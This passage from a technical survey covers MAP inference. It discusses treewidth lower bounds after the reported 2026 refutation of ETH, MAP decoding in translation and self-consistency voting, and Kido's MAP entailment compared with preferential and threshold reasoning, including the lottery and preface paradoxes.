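A well-known result about treewidth has lost the support it relied on. Treewidth is low when a network's variables form small clusters with few links between them, and high when links run between variables all across the network. Standard algorithms for averaging take time that grows exponentially with treewidth but is otherwise modest. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in 2010 that no general-purpose algorithm can be efficient on networks of high treewidth. In 2015 Kwisthout extended the claim to MAP and to three of its four approximations, all except the randomised one.

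Both papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some world satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three sentences to be true, where each is a basic sentence or the negation of one. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n basic sentences takes at least 2^(cn) time.

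In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. Both companies' proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

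The treewidth theorems are still valid, but they assume ETH, which is false, so they no longer give any reason to think that efficient inference needs low treewidth. The refutation of ETH doesn't show that efficient inference is possible without low treewidth either because, as Computational Complexity points out, a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true.

The claim about averaging has support from another source. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) proves that, for networks of yes-or-no variables, no family of graphs with ever-growing treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. The proof does not rely on ETH. It assumes a somewhat strengthened form of P ≠ NP and the grid-minor hypothesis, a conjecture in graph theory that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. The paper also derives sharper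 versions from ETH, but those have lost their support. Kwisthout's claims about approximating MAP do not follow from the theorem that does not rely on ETH.

Researchers are now working out how many other results they can recover. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which allows small savings in the exponent but not a reduction from n to, for example, n^0.99. Many lower bounds still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, instead uses a standard assumption that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points in a graph, and recovers several bounds that involve treewidth. Neither paper's tables of recovered bounds include inference in Bayesian networks.

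The refutation does not affect the completeness results, which compare problems with one another and assume nothing about how long any of them takes. The hardness results for approximation depend on P ≠ NP or its randomised counterpart, both still open. The refutation also makes no practical difference to solving networks today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

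### When the best hypothesis is unlike the others

Even a perfect search can return a misleading hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, which is 11 million times the probability of any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is 0.08. The number of heads will be between 50 and 70 with probability 0.97.

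A reasoner who answers questions from the most probable sequence will expect 40 more heads than she should. If she had taken the number of heads as her hypothesis, MAP would have given 60. This is the same problem as Mr Smith's hiking trails, on a much larger scale. Long sequences always have it because each additional item splits every hypothesis again.

#### Translation

A neural machine translation system predicts a sentence one word at a time, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For years the usual aim was to find the most probable sentence. There are far too many sentences to try them all, so systems used beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the best beginnings, called the beam size. A larger beam gets closer to the true MAP output. Yet in an English–German test in Stahlberg's *Neural Machine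 Translation* (2019), a review of the field, quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell, because the translations became too short.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the most probable output of a neural translation model. Adding a word can never raise a sentence's probability, so their program could discard any beginning that was already less probable than the most probable complete sentence found so far. The search was too slow for practical use, but it showed that beam search had missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. That output was often empty, so the systems had produced usable translations partly because beam search failed to find it.

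An empty output can be the most probable one even when the system gives it little probability. Suppose the system gives probability 0.001 to stopping before the first word, and probability 0.6 to each word of a good 20-word translation. The translation's probability is then 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, so the empty output is about 27 times as probable. The other 99.9% of the probability is spread over a vast number of different wordings, so each one can have a very low probability.

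Stahlberg and Byrne classed the empty outputs as errors of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed them mainly to MAP decoding. They drew random translations from the models and found that these reproduced various statistics of human translations well, whereas the output of beam search differed from them. The most probable translations accounted for so little of the total probability that they called the choice among them "essentially arbitrary". They recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the output with the lowest expected loss over the whole distribution. In practice, a program can sample many translations and pick the one most similar to the rest on average. An approximate version gave competitive results.

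In the coin example, the probabilities are exactly right and the most probable sequence is still unrepresentative, which supports Eikema and Aziz's general point. A bad peak therefore doesn't show that a model is bad. But human translators almost never produce an empty translation, so a system that gives one a probability of 0.001 is also wrong. The error is small, but MAP returns the empty translation if every other output is less probable. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) searched for more such errors using an exact method that finds the top several outputs, not just the first. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, agrees with Eikema and Aziz that we should judge a model by its whole distribution. It also examines what causes the bad peaks and whether MAP-like methods can be useful despite them.

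#### Voting over lines of reasoning

A similar issue arises with language models that reason in steps before they answer. In 2022 the usual procedure was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word every time and so produces one line of reasoning and one answer. Wang and colleagues instead drew 40 lines of reasoning at random for each question and took the most frequent final answer (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022). This improved arithmetic accuracy for all four language models they tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

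The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the vote as summing out the lines of reasoning, which makes it an estimate of marginal MAP. Suppose the most probable single line has probability 0.10 and leads to the answer 18, while five other lines with probability 0.06 each lead to 24. If no other line leads to either number, 24 has probability 0.30 and beats 18 in the vote. The method still picks a single hypothesis, but it picks among answers, which are what the user asked for, rather than among lines of reasoning.

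Voting has since become a standard technique. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes an extension to summaries and open-ended questions, where votes can't simply be counted because two good answers seldom match word for word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents voting as the statistical basis for spending more computation on each answer, with diminishing returns after about 40 samples. It explains that the right answer can win even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

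The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which cannot be true of every question. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, that wrong answer is the marginal MAP answer, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to be selected.

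## Drawing logical conclusions from the most probable world

A MAP reasoner can decide whether to accept any sentence by checking whether it is true in the most probable world. A reasoner who keeps the whole posterior has a probability for each sentence instead, so we need a rule for turning those probabilities into conclusions before we can compare the two.

### Two rules for accepting a conclusion

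Kido defines premises Δ as supporting a conclusion α if p(α|Δ) is at least a fixed threshold t. He calls this Bayesian entailment, though threshold entailment is a more descriptive name. In the wet-grass example, rain has probability 0.6 once we know that the grass is wet, so "the grass is wet" supports "it is raining" only at thresholds up to 0.6. Kido also lets premises with probability zero support every conclusion, because calculating p(α|Δ) would require dividing by zero.

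At the strictest threshold, 1, this is the same as classical consequence if no world has probability zero. If a world does have probability zero, the reasoner ignores it and can draw conclusions that classical logic would reject. *Towards Unifying Logical Entailment and Statistical Estimation* (Kido, 2022) gives an example with the four grass worlds in which wet grass without rain has probability 0. "It is raining" then has probability 1 given that the grass is wet, although it does not follow classically.

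With a threshold below 1, a reasoner who learns something new may have to give up a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Before she looks at the grass, "no rain" has probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so she accepts it at a threshold of 0.6. When she learns that the grass is wet, the probability of "no rain" falls to 0.4 and she can no longer accept it.

For MAP entailment, Kido replaces p(α|Δ) with p(α|w*), which is 1 if α is true in the MAP world w* and 0 otherwise. Every threshold above zero therefore gives the same result. Premises support a conclusion if it is true in the most probable world that satisfies them. Premises with probability zero again support every conclusion.

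### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Logicians already had a similar relation that doesn't use probabilities. Kido and Okamoto trace it to Yoav Shoham's 1987 work. Someone ranks the worlds by how normal they are, and v ≻ w means she considers v more normal than w. No world is more normal than itself, and if u ≻ v and v ≻ w, then u ≻ w. The ordering is total if she ranks every pair of different worlds and partial otherwise.

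Given some premises, a reasoner considers the worlds that satisfy them and discards any world that is less normal than another that also satisfies them. A conclusion is a preferential consequence of the premises if it is true in all the remaining worlds.

To connect the ordering with probability, Kido assumes that a more normal world is never less probable, so v ≻ w implies p(v) ≥ p(w). He then states that every preferential consequence is also a MAP consequence, and that the two relations are identical if the ordering is total. The MAP world is the surviving world with the highest prior, so if probability follows normality, we would expect it to be the most normal surviving world. But ties between worlds complicate this, and Kido's own example contains a tie.

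### Four worlds and a tie

The example has two basic sentences, a and b. Let a be "Ben is out" and b be "Ben has left a note".

| World | Ben is out (a) | Ben has left a note (b) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, no note | false | false | 0.4 |
| At home, note | false | true | 0 |
| Out, no note | true | false | 0.4 |
| Out, note | true | true | 0.2 |

The most normal world is "at home, no note" and the least normal is "at home, note". The two worlds in which Ben is out come in between, and the ordering doesn't rank them against each other.

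Suppose we learn that Ben is out. The two remaining worlds have posteriors of 2/3 (no note) and 1/3 (note), so the MAP reasoner concludes there is no note. Someone who has only the ordering can't conclude anything about the note, because neither world is more normal than the other.

Kido regards this as an advantage. He quotes a 1997 overview by Brewka, Dix and Konolige, who thought that perhaps the greatest technical challenge left for theories of this kind was how to encode preferences among defaults (rules that allow exceptions). Kido addresses this by taking the preferences from posterior probabilities, which change with the evidence.

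However, probabilities cannot represent every partial ordering. Suppose someone considers a calm day more normal than a stormy one but has no view on how a foggy day compares with either. The closest a probability distribution can come to representing "no view" is to make fog as probable as calm and as probable as storm, but then calm and storm would be equally probable. Any single distribution that makes calm more probable than storm therefore also ranks fog above or below at least one of them, which the person did not intend.

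Now suppose we learn only that Ben is out or there is no note ("a or not-b"). This rules out only the world with probability zero, so the other three keep their probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The most normal of them is "at home, no note", so "Ben is at home" is a preferential consequence. But that world is tied with "out, no note" for most probable.

Kido's 2020 definition assumes a single MAP world, and in this case he picks "at home, no note" and concludes that there is no note. That conclusion is true in both tied worlds, so his choice doesn't affect it, but a conclusion about where Ben is would depend on which world he picked.

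Kido and Okamoto define MAP entailment so that a conclusion follows if it is true in *some* most probable world. Under this definition, "Ben is out" and "Ben is at home" both follow from the same premise. If we instead require a conclusion to be true in *all* the most probable worlds, neither sentence follows, so we lose the preferential conclusion that Ben is at home.

Kido and Okamoto need the "some" reading, in which a MAP consequence must be true in at least one of the most probable worlds, to prove that every preferential consequence of consistent premises is a MAP consequence. At least one of the most probable worlds has no world above it in the ordering, and every preferential consequence is true in that world. The proof in Kido's solo paper requires the same reading or an assumption that ties never occur.

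The claim that the two relations are identical for a total ordering is false on both readings. We can make Ben's ordering total by ranking "out, no note" above "out, note", and the probabilities still respect it in Kido's sense. The preferential conclusion is that Ben is at home. On the "some" reading, it also follows that he is out, while on the "all" reading neither conclusion follows.

We can repair both theorems by requiring a more normal world to be strictly more probable. Then no surviving world is more normal than a most probable one, so every preferential consequence is a MAP consequence even on the "all" reading. If the ordering is also total, no two worlds tie, and the two relations agree as long as no world has probability zero. If the premises hold only in a world with probability zero, such as "at home, note", MAP entailment supports every sentence, while preferential consequence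 supports only those true in that world.

From here on, we say that premises MAP-entail a conclusion if it is true in all the most probable of the worlds that satisfy them. This definition keeps the reasoner's conclusions consistent, because they are all true in each of these worlds. It also makes MAP entailment a case of preferential consequence, as long as the premises have a probability above zero. If we rank worlds' normality by probability alone, the most normal worlds that satisfy the premises are exactly the MAP worlds.

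### How far the MAP verdict can be from the probability

With a single MAP world w*, the MAP probability of a sentence is off by at most 1 − m, as we saw earlier. The exact error is the total probability of the worlds where the sentence's truth value differs from its truth value in w*.

Some sentence always reaches this limit. A sentence that describes w* completely is true only in w*, so its probability is m and the MAP reasoner overstates that probability by 1 − m. The overstatement tends to be smaller for less detailed sentences because they may also be true in other worlds.

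When k worlds tie for most probable and α has the same truth value in all of them, the error is at most 1 − km. In Ben's case, given "a or not-b", there is no note in either tied world. "There is no note" has probability 0.8, so the error is 0.2, which equals the bound, 1 − 2 × 0.4. If a sentence is true in some tied worlds and false in others, the MAP reasoner accepts neither the sentence nor its denial.

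The 1 − m bound also shows when MAP and threshold entailment support the same conclusions. Suppose m is at least t and t is above one half. Any sentence true in w* has a probability of at least m, so it passes the threshold. Any sentence false in w* has a probability of at most 1 − m, which is below one half, so it fails. The MAP reasoner and the threshold reasoner therefore accept exactly the same sentences. If there is a single MAP world and m is below t, they disagree at least about the complete description of w*, which only the MAP reasoner accepts.

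This agreement holds for one set of premises and can end when new evidence rules out the most probable world, even if that world had a high probability. Suppose the machine from the earlier example is running normally with probability 0.9. The remaining possibilities are a power cut (0.04), a failed pump (0.03) and a failed valve (0.03). With m = 0.9, the MAP reasoner accepts the same sentences as someone who uses a threshold of 0.9. If the machine then stops, the three causes have the earlier probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the MAP reasoner again denies that a part has failed, although one probably has.

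### When MAP always agrees with "more probable than not"

A reasoner may want to know in advance that this won't happen, whatever she learns. The weakest sensible standard is to accept a sentence if its probability is above one half. If every world has a different, nonzero probability, MAP entailment agrees with this standard for every consistent set of premises exactly when each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined.

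Four worlds with probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07 meet the condition:

- 0.55 is more than 0.25 + 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.45.
- 0.25 is more than 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20.
- 0.13 is more than 0.07.

Whichever worlds remain, the most probable one has more than half of their total probability. If the reasoner learns that the first world is false, the second has a posterior of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. If she then rules out the second, the third has 0.13/0.20, or 0.65. If she rules out only the second, the first has 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73.

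The general proof compares the most probable survivor with the others. Whatever premises we choose, each of the others is less probable than it is. Under the condition, their total probability is also lower than its probability, so m is above one half. A sentence's probability is therefore above one half if it is true in the MAP world and below one half if it is false there.

Conversely, suppose that some world w is no more probable than all the less probable worlds combined. If we choose premises that leave only w and those worlds, then w is the MAP world, but its posterior probability is at most one half. The MAP reasoner accepts the complete description of w, while someone who requires a probability above one half does not.

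The two standards usually differ when worlds are tied, too. If three equally probable worlds are left, a sentence true in two of them has probability 2/3, but the MAP reasoner doesn't accept it because it is false in the third. Two tied worlds cause the same problem if a less probable world is also left. A sentence true in that world and in one of the tied worlds has a probability above one half, but the MAP reasoner doesn't accept it. The only harmless tie is between the two least probable worlds of all. When only those two are left, a sentence is accepted under either standard exactly when it is true in both worlds.

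Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases*, call probabilities of this kind big-stepped and credit Snow with considering them earlier. They used big-stepped probabilities to interpret rules of the form "generally, if α then β". Earlier probabilistic interpretations relied on infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

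*A Logic with Big-Stepped Probabilities That Can Model Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Doder, 2011) builds the conditions for big-stepped probabilities into the axioms of a formal logic: no world has probability zero, no two worlds are equally probable, and each world is more probable than all the less probable ones together. In this logic, "if α, then generally β" means that β is more probable than not given α. Under these conditions, that holds exactly when β is true in the most probable world where α is true.

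Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004), in *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*, also arrive at big-stepped probabilities, but by asking when a person can accept everything she considers more probable than not and still reason from it by ordinary logic. They show that this requires a property they call negligibility. For any three mutually exclusive possibilities A, B and C, if "A or B" is more likely than C, and "A or C" is more likely than B, then A alone must be more likely than "B or C".

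The example of the stopped machine violates this property. If A is a power cut and B and C are the two failures, both conditions hold, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. But A has a probability of only 0.4, against 0.6 for "B or C". Dubois and colleagues concede that, from a probabilistic point of view, the property is "debatable if not very strange". They still think it captures something about acceptance, since a person should take a proposition for granted only if it is much more likely than its denial.

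Few realistic distributions over complete worlds are big-stepped. Each world has to be more probable than all the less probable worlds combined, so if we add up the probabilities from the least probable world upward, the total at least doubles with each world added. With N worlds, the least probable one must therefore have a probability below 1/2^(N−1). Five basic sentences give 32 worlds, so this limit is less than one in two billion. With ten basic sentences and 1,024 worlds, it is about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

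The condition can easily fail, even in a small example. Suppose a boiler's pump, valve and fan fail independently, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The most probable world, in which all three work, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, just over half. The next most probable world, in which only the fan has failed, has probability 0.216, and the other six have a total probability of 0.280. If an engineer learns that at least one part has failed, the MAP world becomes the one where only the fan has failed. From this she concludes that the pump and the valve both work, although the probability that at least one of them has failed is 0.280/0.496, or about 0.56.

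A stricter threshold requires probabilities to fall more steeply from each world to the next. MAP entailment agrees with a threshold t above one half, whatever the premises, if no two worlds are equally probable and each world is at least t/(1 − t) times as probable as all the less probable worlds combined. For t = 0.9, this factor is 9, which four worlds with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001 meet exactly.

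Even when the agreement about which sentences to accept is complete, the MAP reasoner can be too confident in those sentences. If the four worlds have probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07, she never accepts a sentence less probable than its denial, but she treats the complete description of the first world as certain when its probability is 0.55.

### Premises that contradict each other

So far the premises have been consistent. If one neighbour tells us that the grass is wet and another that it is dry, no world satisfies both reports. Under Kido's 2020 convention, the two reports support every sentence, as in classical logic. They also support every sentence as a preferential consequence, because no world remains in which a conclusion could be false.

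Kido and Okamoto avoid this by allowing for noise. In their model, a sentence counts as having its actual truth value in a world with probability μ and the opposite value with probability 1 − μ. A premise that is false in a world therefore makes that world less probable without ruling it out. A world where j of n premises are true has likelihood μʲ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Every world makes exactly one of "wet" and "not wet" true, so the two reports together have the same likelihood, μ(1 − μ), in every world. This factor cancels, so the posterior equals the prior. The MAP reasoner goes back to the world that was most probable before she heard anything, with dry grass and no rain. She has learned nothing from the contradictory reports, which seems sensible.

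The factor cancels only if μ is less than 1, because otherwise every likelihood is zero. Kido and Okamoto therefore let μ approach 1. In the limit, only the worlds that make the largest possible number of premises true have a probability above zero, and the ratios between their probabilities are the same as in the prior. If the premises are consistent and at least one world that satisfies them all has a prior probability above zero, only such worlds remain, and the method gives the same answers as before.

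Counting premises has a drawback, because we can write the same information as one sentence or as several. The following table uses the wet-grass priors:

| Premises | Probability of rain | MAP world |
|---|---|---|
| "rain"; "wet"; "not wet" | 1 | Rain, grass wet |
| "rain and wet"; "not wet" | 0.5 | No rain, grass dry |
| "rain and wet and not wet" | 0.4 | No rain, grass dry |

With three separate premises, at most two can be true in the same world, and this happens only in the two rainy worlds. When "rain" and "wet" form one sentence, the maximum is one out of two, which also holds in the dry world without rain. A single contradictory premise is false in all four worlds, so we are back at the prior. Kido (2024), in *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Symbolic Reasoning from Data*, obtains the same three probabilities, and Kido and Okamoto get 1, 2/3 and 1/2 for a similar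 set of premises when all four worlds are equally probable.

Splitting a contradictory premise can change both the MAP answer and the posterior average, whereas splitting a hypothesis could change only the MAP answer. In the model, each sentence is a separate report with its own chance of error, so the top row makes sense if three witnesses each made one statement. If one person said all of it at once, there is no reason to count "rain" as a separate report.

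If the noise is not close to zero, the MAP reasoner may not accept her own premises, even if they are consistent. Suppose μ = 0.55 and the only premise is "the grass is wet". The dry world without rain now has weight 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, while the wet world with rain has 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. She concludes that the grass is dry, because the report is too unreliable to outweigh her prior.

### Kido's return to the full sum

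Kido's later papers use the full posterior instead of the MAP world. His 2022 paper uses the sum over all worlds to handle classical consequence, contradictory premises and counterfactual questions. It says the model's relation to nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new premises can overturn old conclusions, is "still unclear". MAP entailment had provided that link in the 2020 papers.

Kido (2023), in *A Simple Generative Model of Logical Reasoning and Statistical Learning*, makes the full sum much faster to compute. Each observation in the data belongs to exactly one world, and a world's probability is its share of the observations. A program can therefore find the probability of a sentence by calculating the share of observations that belong to worlds where the sentence is true. The time this takes grows with the number of observations, not the number of worlds. Thirty basic sentences give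 about a billion worlds, but a thousand observations can belong to at most a thousand of them. Kido's two 2024 papers, the one on symbolic reasoning and *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Reasoning and Learning*, use the same sum.

In this setting, MAP no longer saves much computation, since finding the most common world also takes a pass through the data. It may also give few conclusions. If a thousand observations all belong to different worlds, those worlds tie, and the MAP reasoner accepts only what is true in all of them. But the savings from Kido's method depend on having the observations as a list. They don't carry over to a Bayesian network, whose tables can give a positive probability to all of the billion worlds.

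The method also gives probability zero to any world that nobody has observed. In an example from the 2022 paper, three of ten observations are of birds, and all three birds fly. The sentence "if it is a bird, it flies" therefore has probability 1, which Kido attributes to a lack of data. An eleventh observation, of a bird that doesn't fly, lowers that probability to 10/11. The probability that something flies given that it is a bird falls further, from 1 to 3/4. Both before and after the eleventh observation, the MAP reasoner concludes that a bird flies, because the most probable world with a bird in it is still one where it flies.

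## Combining and revising default conclusions

A default conclusion is one that a reasoner draws because it normally holds, and drops if further evidence counts against it. Someone who knows that it is Saturday may conclude that parking in town will be hard, then change her mind when she hears that snow has closed the roads. Reasoners usually combine several such conclusions, use one as a premise for the next, and have to decide which to keep when they learn something new.

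Logicians have proposed rules for combining and revising default conclusions. MAP entailment satisfies all five rules below, but as a result it accepts some very improbable conclusions. Threshold entailment can violate each of the five.

### Five rules

Write α ⇒ β for "α supports β".

| Rule | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | From α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ (β and γ) | On Saturdays there is normally a market, and the buses are normally full. So on Saturdays there is normally a market with full buses. |
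| Cut | From α ⇒ β and (α and β) ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ γ | On Saturdays there is normally a market. On Saturdays with a market, parking is normally hard. So on Saturdays parking is normally hard. |
| Cautious Monotony | From α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, infer (α and β) ⇒ γ | On Saturdays there is normally a market, and parking is normally hard. So on Saturdays with a market, parking is normally hard. |
| Or | From α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ, infer (α or β) ⇒ γ | Parking is normally hard on Saturdays and on public holidays. So it is normally hard on a day that is one or the other. |
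| Rational Monotony | From α ⇒ γ, infer (α and β) ⇒ γ, unless α ⇒ not-β | On Saturdays parking is normally hard, and Saturday is no reason to expect dry weather. So on wet Saturdays parking is normally hard. |

Classical logic has a stronger rule, Monotony, under which a conclusion still holds when any new premise is added. Default reasoning cannot use this rule, as the snow example shows, but two of the rules keep part of it. Under Cautious Monotony, a reasoner keeps her conclusions when she learns something she already accepted. Under Rational Monotony, she keeps them when she learns anything she had not expected to be false.

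### Why MAP entailment obeys them

MAP entailment depends only on the most probable worlds in which the premises are true, which we can call the top worlds for those premises. The And rule holds because, if β and γ are each true in all the top worlds for α, so is "β and γ". The Or rule holds because every top world for "α or β" is a top world for α or a top world for β.

If β is true in all the top worlds for α, then "α and β" has exactly the same top worlds as α. Adding β to the premises therefore yields no new conclusions (Cut) and removes none (Cautious Monotony).

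For Rational Monotony, suppose only that β is true in at least one top world for α. The top worlds for "α and β" are then the top worlds for α in which β is true, so anything true in all the top worlds for α is true in these as well.

The argument uses probability only to sort worlds into levels. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor study any arrangement of this kind, which they call a ranked model. Each world has a rank, and a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in all the best-ranked worlds where the premises are true. They prove that every ranked model satisfies all five rules, along with some simpler ones, such as that every sentence supports itself. They call a consequence relation with these properties rational, and they also prove that every rational relation comes from some ranked model.

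We can turn any finite ranked model into probabilities by giving worlds of equal rank the same probability and worse-ranked worlds a lower one. With finitely many basic sentences, the MAP entailment relations are therefore exactly the rational relations, except for the one in which everything supports everything. Lehmann and Magidor argue that any reasonable method of drawing default conclusions should be rational in this sense, and MAP meets that standard.

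Rational Monotony can fail if the ranking is not complete enough. In the earlier case, someone considers a calm day more normal than a stormy one and has no view on where fog ranks. Her most normal days are calm or foggy, so she concludes that there will be no storm. She does not conclude that the day will be calm, so news that it won't be calm contradicts nothing she expected. But that news leaves only fog and storm, and she ranks neither above the other. She therefore has to give up "no storm", which violates Rational Monotony. Lehmann and Magidor credit the logician David Makinson with a counterexample of the same structure.

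Obeying the rules is no evidence that the conclusions are probable. Someone who ranked the worlds by drawing lots would obey all five.

### How a threshold breaks the rules

Kido shows with two small distributions that threshold entailment violates Cautious Monotony and Cut. Here are his numbers for a threshold of 0.8:

| World | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both true | 0.60 | 0.64 |
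| Only a true | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Only b true | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a and b each have probability 0.8, so the reasoner accepts both. She then learns that b is true, as she already believed. The probability of a falls to 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and she has to give it up, which violates Cautious Monotony. This also violates Rational Monotony, since she had no reason to expect b to be false. The example violates the And rule as well, because "a and b" has a probability of only 0.6.

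In the second case, a has probability 0.8. Given a, "a and b" has probability 0.64/0.80 = 0.8, so a supports it. By Cut, she should accept "a and b" without a as a premise, but its probability is then 0.64.

The Or rule fails as well. Suppose a club has eight members under thirty who both sing and dance, two older members who only sing, and two older members who only dance. Eight of the ten singers are under thirty, and so are eight of the ten dancers. But only eight of the twelve members who sing or dance are under thirty (0.67).

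Kido finds that weaker versions of Cut and Cautious Monotony still hold. A reasoner can safely add or remove a premise β if β follows from the other premises by classical logic. Such a β rules out no further worlds, so it leaves every probability unchanged.

James Hawthorne had already asked in 1996 which rules are safe for a threshold reasoner, whatever her threshold and her probabilities. His answer, System O, guarantees that a conclusion is at least as probable as the least probable of the premises behind it. It replaces the risky rules with weaker relatives:

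- In place of Or, it has a version for α and β that cannot both be true.
- In place of And, it has a version that requires one of the two conclusions to be certain given α.
- In place of Cautious Monotony, it allows the step from α ⇒ (β and γ) to (α and β) ⇒ γ. This is safe because the probability of γ given "α and β" is the probability of "β and γ" given α, divided by a number no greater than 1.

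Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference*, studied how the rules for probabilistic and non-probabilistic reasoning differ, and conjectured that System O contains every safe rule with finitely many premises. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds refuted the conjecture in 2009. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, gives one of their simplest counterexamples. Suppose a parcel may be in any one of three warehouses, and for each pair of warehouses, "it is in one of these two" supports "it will arrive by Friday". Then "it is in one of the three" also supports "it will arrive by Friday".

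If x means "it will arrive by Friday" and t is the threshold, then p(x and pair) ≥ t × p(pair) for each pair of warehouses. Adding the three inequalities counts every warehouse twice on both sides, so halving the result gives the inequality for all three together. This is why the rule is safe. The rule does not follow from System O, and Paris and Simmonds had to add an infinite family of such rules to obtain a complete set.

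### Trains, prefaces and lotteries

Suppose twenty trains run independently, and each is on time with probability 0.9. In the most probable world they are all on time, so the MAP reasoner accepts that every train will be on time, although the probability of this is only about 0.12 (0.9²⁰) and the expected number of late trains is two. A reasoner who accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.9 also accepts, for each train, that it will be on time, but she doesn't accept that any two will both be on time, because the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

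Makinson noticed a similar situation in 1964 while reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. The author presumably believed every statement in the book, yet acknowledged in the preface that errors must remain. Makinson concluded that the author was rational even though his beliefs could not all be true. A MAP reasoner could not honestly write such a preface, because if each statement is probable and errors are independent, the most probable world is one in which the whole book is correct. She keeps her beliefs consistent by rejecting the claim most likely to be true, that the book contains a mistake.

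Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, first published in 1961, is the corresponding problem for thresholds. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket loses with probability 0.999999. If a probability of 0.99 is enough for acceptance, we should accept that ticket 1 will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. We should then accept, by And, that no ticket will win, although we know that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because at any threshold t below 1 a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same contradiction. Kyburg, who called the insistence on And "conjunctivitis", concluded that we should give it up.

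MAP avoids this paradox but has a different problem with lotteries. Suppose a hundred people have one ticket each, and one of them, Clara, buys an extra. She wins with probability 2/101, or about 0.02, and everyone else with probability 1/101, so the MAP reasoner accepts that Clara will win. Without the extra ticket, all hundred entrants would have tied, and the reasoner would have accepted only that one of them will win. The extra ticket therefore takes the reasoner from having no opinion about who will win to being certain of something that is 98% likely to be false.

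John Venn objected to this kind of reasoning in 1876. He considered a case with many improbable alternatives, one of them slightly more probable than the rest, and wrote that accepting that one "seems distinctly an error". He thought we should disbelieve each alternative and accept only that one or another of them is true. Makinson compares the case to a lottery in which one person holds two tickets, and reads Venn as partly anticipating Kyburg's paradox.

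### Accepting first or updating first

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, show that thresholds also cause trouble when beliefs change. They consider a reasoner who accepts every sentence whose probability meets a threshold, together with everything that follows from those sentences. Suppose her threshold is 3/4 and three tickets have chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Tickets 2 and 3 each have a 3/4 chance of losing, so she accepts that both will lose and therefore that ticket 1 will win. Then she learns that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. Ticket 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, which is still below her threshold, and ticket 2's chance of losing falls to 2/3. She therefore stops believing that ticket 1 will win, even though it has become more likely to win.

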